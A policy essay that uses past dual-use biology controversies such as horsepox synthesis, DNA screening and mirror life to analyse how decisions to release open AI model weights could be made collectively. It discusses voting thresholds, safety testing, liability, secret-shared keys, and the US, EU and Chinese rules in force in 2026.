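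Two leading journals rejected the paper. One reportedly told Evans that the paper offered too little new knowledge to justify the trouble of a security review, so its refusal was only partly about danger. Several scientists and public health experts wrote to ask PLOS, the next publisher, not to publish it. A PLOS committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but its deliberations remain private. The paper appeared in January 2018. As Inglesby observes, an author needs only one willing journal, just as someone with a harmful AI model needs only one willing host.

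Tonix may have paid for this risky experiment because of a misunderstanding that better communication could have cleared up. In an interview reported by KPBS (2018), the head of Tonix said he would not have been interested in making the virus if he had known that a natural sample was available. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had one. Inglesby says that the CDC would have shared it, though Lentzos wrote that the CDC would not let Evans's team use its samples commercially.

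Again, there is no known case of misuse. In *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall expected such work to remain difficult even after publication, which would rule out some potential attackers. Replying to critics in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) wrote that probably no virus is now beyond the reach of synthetic biology. Many critics would agree but see this as a reason to publish less.

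The experiment may also have made similar ones seem normal. In 2020 Tonix announced that it had made vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) found that almost nobody reacted. Vaccinia was already widely available because smallpox vaccines contain it, so making it probably added less risk than the first experiment.

No known attack has followed any of these publications, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that they were safe. If publication in each of the five disputes, over mousepox, polio, the 1918 virus, H5N1 and horsepox, had carried an independent 20% chance of eventually leading to an attack, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of them did. The information also can't be withdrawn, so someone could use it decades from now.

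### Applying the curse to biology

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the experiment was a case of the unilateralist's curse. In a passage that Lentzos quotes, he imagines 100 scientists who each consider in good faith whether to make the virus, which will be made if even one of them is in favour.

The number is only an illustration, and far fewer laboratories probably had the skill, money and motive to make horsepox. By Bostrom and colleagues' formula, reducing the number of actors from 100 to five lowers the chance that somebody mistakenly takes a step worth −2 from 90% to 11%. Tonix also hoped to profit, so the case isn't purely one of well-meaning people misjudging the public good.

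Lentzos concludes that scientists should make such decisions collectively. She also wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that researchers, funders and publishers would have to show that a study is not dangerous. Showing that would be very hard for much of biology. Lewis and colleagues point out that even a paper on how an ordinary drug works could help someone make a germ that resists it.

Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence from the public record until someone had developed a treatment. This made it harder for other laboratories to work on a treatment, and kept them from discovering that the first team had overestimated the danger. When they eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

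Lewis and colleagues recommend considering who would use the information. A few sophisticated attackers would probably discover an obvious danger themselves, so publishing it may mostly help defenders. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising even an obvious danger is risky, because they might never have found it. Lewis and colleagues also suggest considering the hazard before an experiment begins, because a late attempt at secrecy can draw attention to what people want to hide, as a public argument over a finished paper often does.

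### Journals, funders and DNA suppliers

In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals agreed that they would sometimes need to change or refuse a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. The agreement was voluntary, and each journal still decides for itself. Holtcamp describes a later survey in which only about 12 of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on research that people could misuse. One editor who had handled such papers had never heard the usual term for them, "dual use".

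Funders can intervene before anyone does the experiment. After the H5N1 dispute, the US health department introduced a special review for some influenza research in 2013. The department's agencies could fund a project only if the reviewers approved it, and could still decline. One condition for approval was that the virus could arise naturally. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because research on a virus that nature would never produce can create the danger it is supposed to guard against. The government's 2024 policy left that condition out.

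Such reviews need not burden most scientists. Holtcamp describes a check of 3,444 NIH project summaries in which reviewers flagged about 100 as possibly dual-use. In a separate check of 734 research registrations, they flagged 1.6% for closer attention, then decided that none could readily be used to harm the public.

The main weakness of funding rules is that they cover only research the funder pays for. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy to stop federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers some experiments that make germs more harmful or contagious. According to Jones Day (2026), the policy states that stopping all such work, including privately funded projects, would require an act of Congress. A rule based on federal funding would not have covered the horsepox work.

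Companies that sell synthetic DNA can act later still, after information is public but before someone uses it to make a virus. They compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. Gammack complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is still largely voluntary, and that a supplier that skips it may win the order. He runs a DNA company that already pays for screening, so he would benefit from a rule that made his competitors pay too. But the weakness is real, because a buyer whom careful suppliers would refuse can order from a careless one.

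A US policy of 5 November 2026 partly deals with this. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, whose screening software the government will test. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not approved. Researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, but two bills before Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded researchers.

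Support for a general law is unusually broad. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

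### The call not to build mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite ones. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural enemies could control it, so it might spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. Nobody had made one, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, without strong evidence that it would be safe.

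Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves. As in 1974, the appeal was more convincing because it came partly from people who could have done the work. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee also recommended a global moratorium. The call has no legal force and has not faced a serious test. Nobody yet knows how to build a mirror cell and no company is close to selling one, which makes it easier to promise not to build them.

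### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Dangerous biology | Release of AI weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take the first step | Laboratories with the right skills and equipment | A few developers for a leading model |
| Who can build on it | Other trained biologists | Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware |
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing for a paper | From less than a cent to about $70 for a very large model |
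| Physical skill needed to cause harm | Usually a great deal | None for hacking; a great deal for biology |
| Who pays | Often governments, which can set conditions | Mostly private companies |
| Who can refuse to publish | Journals | Hosting sites |
| Later obstacle | DNA suppliers | The same suppliers for biology; the target's own defences for hacking |

About as many developers could first release a leading model as there were laboratories in some of these disputes, so a pause among developers is at least conceivable. But AI developers compete for customers, which the scientists of 1974 mostly did not. Once a model is public, far more people can modify it than could repeat the horsepox experiment.

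Copying is easy in both cases, but a paper is of little use to someone without the skill to do the work. Lewis and colleagues note that much of this skill never appears in print, because scientists learn it by practice. AI could narrow this gap, since models already outperform experts on questions about laboratory procedures. Yet in a 2025 study, AI models did not give novices the expected help with real laboratory work. A later analysis, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice. Newer models may do better.

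Hacking requires no laboratory, and a criminal who downloads a model capable of it can start the same day. The lack of known attacks after dangerous biology papers is therefore little reassurance about releasing such models.

AI also lacks the kind of funder that made the 1976 rules enforceable. A government can threaten to withdraw a university's grants, but it can't do this to a company that pays for its own training runs. Privately funded research has been the gap in American biology rules for over a decade, and nearly all the leading AI developers would fall into it under similar rules. Hosting sites resemble journals but have less leverage, because a developer with a popular model can publish the weights on its own website, whereas a scientist usually needs a journal's approval to build a career.

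Some developers have limited the danger before release by leaving out training data. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, an open model, on DNA from across the living world, but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. As with filtered language models, later users with the right data and expertise can restore some of the missing ability through further training. The exclusion was also voluntary, and another group could train a similar model without it.

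## Which rules would give the decision to a group?

The Arc Institute's precautions with Evo 2 did not bind other developers. When only some developers hold back, those who don't still make the decision. A rule that gave the decision to a group would have to persuade or stop the developer least willing to hold back.

Bostrom and colleagues first try to persuade people to be less ready to act alone, and equally less ready to block an action alone. People can follow this "principle of conformity" by sharing their evidence, adjusting their estimates, or keeping their estimates but letting the group decide.

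### Three ways to follow the principle of conformity

When developers can share their evidence, doing so works best. In the earlier example of five developers and a release worth −1, combining all their evidence and acting on the result would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 58% to about 1%. But developers can't share evidence with competitors they haven't identified, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. For example, a developer that explained in detail how its model had helped to design a virus would reveal some of the information it wanted to withhold.

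People may also keep disagreeing after they have heard everything. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that this cannot happen among perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs and know one another's conclusions. Real people rarely start from the same beliefs, so the proof has limited use. But a rational developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, much as a careful bidder does in an auction.

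A developer's choice to release a model matters only if every other developer holds back, so it should ask what the release would be worth in that case. In Bostrom and colleagues' calculation, this reasoning sets the bar at 0.54 for two developers. On its own, an estimate of 0.54 suggests a true value of about 0.27, because high estimates are partly luck. If the other developer's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value falls further, to zero. The bar rises to 1 with four developers, and the same calculation puts it at about 1.1 with five and 1.5 with ten.

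Deferring to the group takes less calculation. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a developer may keep believing the others are wrong as long as it does what they decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias towards action, but it wouldn't correct that person's mistakes, and hardly anyone would accept it. More realistically, actors could obey existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could imagine a vote and follow the likely result. Even people who overestimate how many others agree with them would then act alone less often, provided they realise they are more optimistic than most.

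On Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, a group of five would on average get the following share of the benefit that perfect judgement would bring:

| How the five decide | Share of the benefit | What each must know about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 53% | Nothing |
| One arbitrary member decides | 71% | Which member decides |
| Each sets a higher bar | 83% | How many there are, how accurate they are, and that they use the same bar |
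| Majority vote | 88% | Who they are and how they vote |
| They pool their evidence | 91% | Who they are and everything they have learned |

Letting all five developers act on their own estimates is worse than choosing one of them at random to decide. A vote does nearly as well as pooling the evidence, and the developers need to share much less information.

All these methods assume that everyone complies. If one of the five ignores the vote and follows its own estimate, the chance of a mistaken release at −1 rises from 3% to 17%. If that developer is also one standard deviation more optimistic than the rest, the chance is 51%. A voluntary principle can therefore improve the decisions of developers who want to cooperate, but a single holdout can undo most of the improvement.

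### How large a majority, and who should vote?

A simple majority makes sense when the possible harm and the possible benefit are about equal. Weitzman works out what to do when they are not, using the example of countries that disagree about how much to cool the planet. Suppose that each unit of cooling beyond what a person wants is three times as bad as each unit short of it. If a share *f* of the world's people want more cooling, one more unit is worthwhile when

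f > 3(1 − f)

which means that *f* must be more than three-quarters. Weitzman therefore proposes that any increase should need the support of three-quarters of the votes, while a quarter should be enough for a decrease.

In the earlier example, five equally populous countries want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. Four of them (80%) would vote to go from 0 to 1, but only three (60%) would vote to go from 1 to 2. Only one, less than a quarter, would vote to go back to 0. The world ends up with 1 unit, the best amount on these assumptions, instead of the 10 that the free driver would impose.

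For a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model, the same reasoning would require 91% support if each opponent stood to lose ten times as much as each supporter stood to gain. Sah and Stiglitz's committee of eleven needed only seven approvals, or 64%, when the harm was ten times the gain. The committee needed a smaller majority because its members want the same thing but make different mistakes, whereas Weitzman's voters want different things. A panel of experts judging whether a model is dangerous can therefore use a smaller majority than an assembly of the people who would bear the harm.

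Weitzman's rule for decreases could work for a general limit on how capable an open model may be, but not for a model that people have already downloaded. Raising the limit could require three-quarters of the votes, while lowering it for future models could require only a quarter.

Weitzman would weight countries' votes by population and create an executive to penalise those that disobey. He admits the plan is almost surely naive, since binding international votes have very few precedents. For AI, population weights would give the United States about 4% of the votes and India and China together about 35%, enough to block any increase. Washington seems unlikely to accept this while American companies lead the field.

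A vote among the developers themselves would be easier to arrange, but it would leave out nearly everyone who bears the risk. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle who should vote. They describe a case in which five nations are able to cool the planet and four agree to obey a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that excluding it may be fair, since it refuses the sacrifice the others are making, and may encourage nations to cooperate. But losing its vote would not stop a nation from cooling the planet or a developer from publishing its model.

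### Testing before release

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Testers would check whether a model has dangerous abilities in hacking or biology and whether it might act against its users' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt.

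Tests provide shared evidence, but testing alone leaves the release decision with each developer. If tests halved the size of each developer's error, the chance that at least one of five would mistakenly release the model worth −1 would fall from 58% to 11%. The drop would be smaller if all five relied on a test with the same blind spot. A developer that cares mainly about its own profits could pass the results to the authorities and release the model anyway. To prevent this, the law would also have to specify which results rule out a release and who may enforce that rule.

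Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access instead of a single pass mark. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable for science, only approved researchers could download it, as with medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could run experiments without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

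Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. This could give the decision to people with broader knowledge than any one developer. In the tier for approved researchers, any recipient can leak the weights, which was also a weakness of Meta's first LLaMA release. The sandbox avoids this risk but limits what researchers can learn about a model's internals.

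Tiers also don't restrain a developer that doesn't adopt them. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it kept the weights private. Özcan and colleagues point out that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less useful than Opus 4 for making weapons, but no common threshold required DeepSeek to test for this.

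### Agreements, liability and shared keys

Developers could agree among themselves not to publish certain models. The leading American companies have shown some willingness to wait. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules, and that both cited their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. But each company decided for itself, and both already keep their best weights private. An agreement between them would not restrain a developer whose business depends on open models.

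Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause, even if they never signed an agreement. Suppose that a company expects to earn $50 million from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. If it had to pay for all the damage, its expected cost would be $100 million and it would do better not to release. But if it could pay only $1 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost would be $10 million and it would still release. A company that could pay for all the damage but honestly put the chance at 0.1% would also expect to pay $10 million, so liability would not correct the over-optimism that causes the unilateralist's curse.

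Compulsory insurance might help, because a release would go ahead only if an insurer also thought the risk was low. An insurer that saw a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage would charge at least $100 million for full cover. Victims would still have to show which model caused the damage, which is often impossible after a cyberattack. The courts might also be unable to reach a foreign developer or an anonymous group.

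Cryptography could enforce a group's decision even on a participant unwilling to follow it. A developer could encrypt a finished model and divide the key among five organisations using secret sharing. Software makes the key one point on a random parabola and gives each organisation a different point on it. Any three points reveal the parabola, and therefore the key, but two reveal nothing about the key. If the developer then deleted its own copies of the key and the weights, no organisation could publish the model unless two others agreed.

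Unlike a promise, this would work even if one or two organisations wanted to cheat. It would have the same low error rate as a three-of-five vote if the organisations judged independently. But somebody holds the complete weights while training the model, and everyone else has to trust that nobody kept a copy. Pluralis's sliced weights could avoid this problem if no one, including Pluralis, ever held every slice. The organisations would also have to decrypt the model to use it, so they would need secure machines whose operators couldn't extract the weights.

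The method protects only models whose developers choose to use it. Someone who dislikes the group's decision can train a similar model elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network may have no central server or organiser through which the group could switch it off once it is running.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over open models. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026). Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

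These powers can bind a large company that wants to do business in Europe. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they publish, so it might not act until thousands of people have copied the weights. It can order the developer to take down the original, but the copies will remain. Most people who modify models also fall below the threshold for being treated as providers.

The American federal government relies mainly on companies' cooperation. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a programme in which companies may give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared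 US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had still not published the framework in September.

The exemption spares small developers a burden, and a voluntary American programme could not have forced Moonshot to take part anyway. But because of the exemption, the government tests only models that their developers can still correct or switch off, not those that nobody can recall after release.

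Several states have gone further:

| State | Main duties for large developers | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework and reports on models, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar duties, plus independent audits | From January 2027; annual audits from 2028 |

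The details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and, for the Illinois audits, from Tam, in *United States*. These duties help outsiders learn what a developer is doing, but don't give them a vote on a release. New York's law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not apply to a volunteer network. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

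Volunteer networks also fit poorly into rules written for companies. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) complains that many proposals assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. He says open-source developers persuaded California lawmakers to fix several such mismatches without giving up the bills' safety aims. His account is a good argument for consulting these developers early, but it leaves open whom a regulator should hold responsible when dozens of strangers each have the whole model.

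Congress may eventually give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan is revising a separate House bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not yet accepted the changes. Democrats won both houses in November and many of them want stricter rules, but none of these proposals was law at the start of December.

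Chinese rules from 2023 apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. *Model Panic*, an opinion piece from R Street, an American think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, says Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits could bind Moonshot and DeepSeek more effectively than any American rule, though their purpose might be to protect a national advantage rather than the public.

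### When each nation decides for itself

A national law can bind every developer in the country without removing the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if actors obey their own governments, the nations become the unilateralists, and the nation with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

Suppose five countries each have a developer able to release a model worth −1. Each country appoints a panel of five judges who decide by majority, so each panel wrongly approves the release 3% of the time. The chance that at least one country approves is then 15%, much lower than the 58% chance of a release when each developer decides alone. With twenty countries, however, it rises to 47%. A country that appoints no panel, or wants its companies to gain from the others' caution, would raise the chance further. The European Union reduces this problem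 by making one decision for 27 countries, but it can't decide on releases elsewhere.

The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline show how little one government may achieve alone. The US Commerce Department imposed them on 12 June 2026 because of concerns about hacking. R Street notes that the next day, the company now called Z.ai released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download. Within weeks, security researchers found it about as good as leading American models at discovering software flaws. In British and American government tests published in July, it did much worse than the best American models at turning known flaws into working attacks, so the controls may still have denied attackers some capability. But the controls stopped the models whose use the developer could monitor.

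Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Axios reports that after Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue. These could help the two governments share evidence, which is the mildest of Bostrom and colleagues' remedies. A binding vote would go much further, because each government would have to let the other help decide what its own companies may publish.

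### The cost of a power to refuse

Any group that can stop the developer least willing to hold back can also stop a developer who is right to go ahead. The Commerce Department's order kept Anthropic's models from their legitimate users for 18 days. R Street argues that the shutdown helped Chinese competitors and showed customers that Washington could switch off American AI. R Street is likely to stress these harms because of its position, but a hospital that depended on one of the models would have had good reason to look for an alternative.

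One government department made that decision, so it was no better protected against a single mistaken judgement than a release by one company. Even when a group votes, the officials who run the process can greatly influence the result. They may choose the members, set the threshold for testing or take a long time to schedule a review. Companies with large legal departments can survive such delays better than a small developer or a volunteer project can, so a rule meant to share power could protect the biggest firms.

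Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. This is a fair warning about fixed limits on computing power or test scores, because developers can soon build harmless models that exceed them or dangerous models that stay below them. But it is too pessimistic about a rule that names who decides and lets experts update the technical tests.

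A law could reduce an administrator's power by making delays end automatically. For example, it could hold back every model above a set capability level for 30 days, then allow its release unless a majority of an independent panel voted to extend the hold. An official could not block a model by doing nothing, and most of the useful models would be delayed by only a month. But if the panel failed to meet in time, a dangerous model could be released, and a later vote could not undo that.
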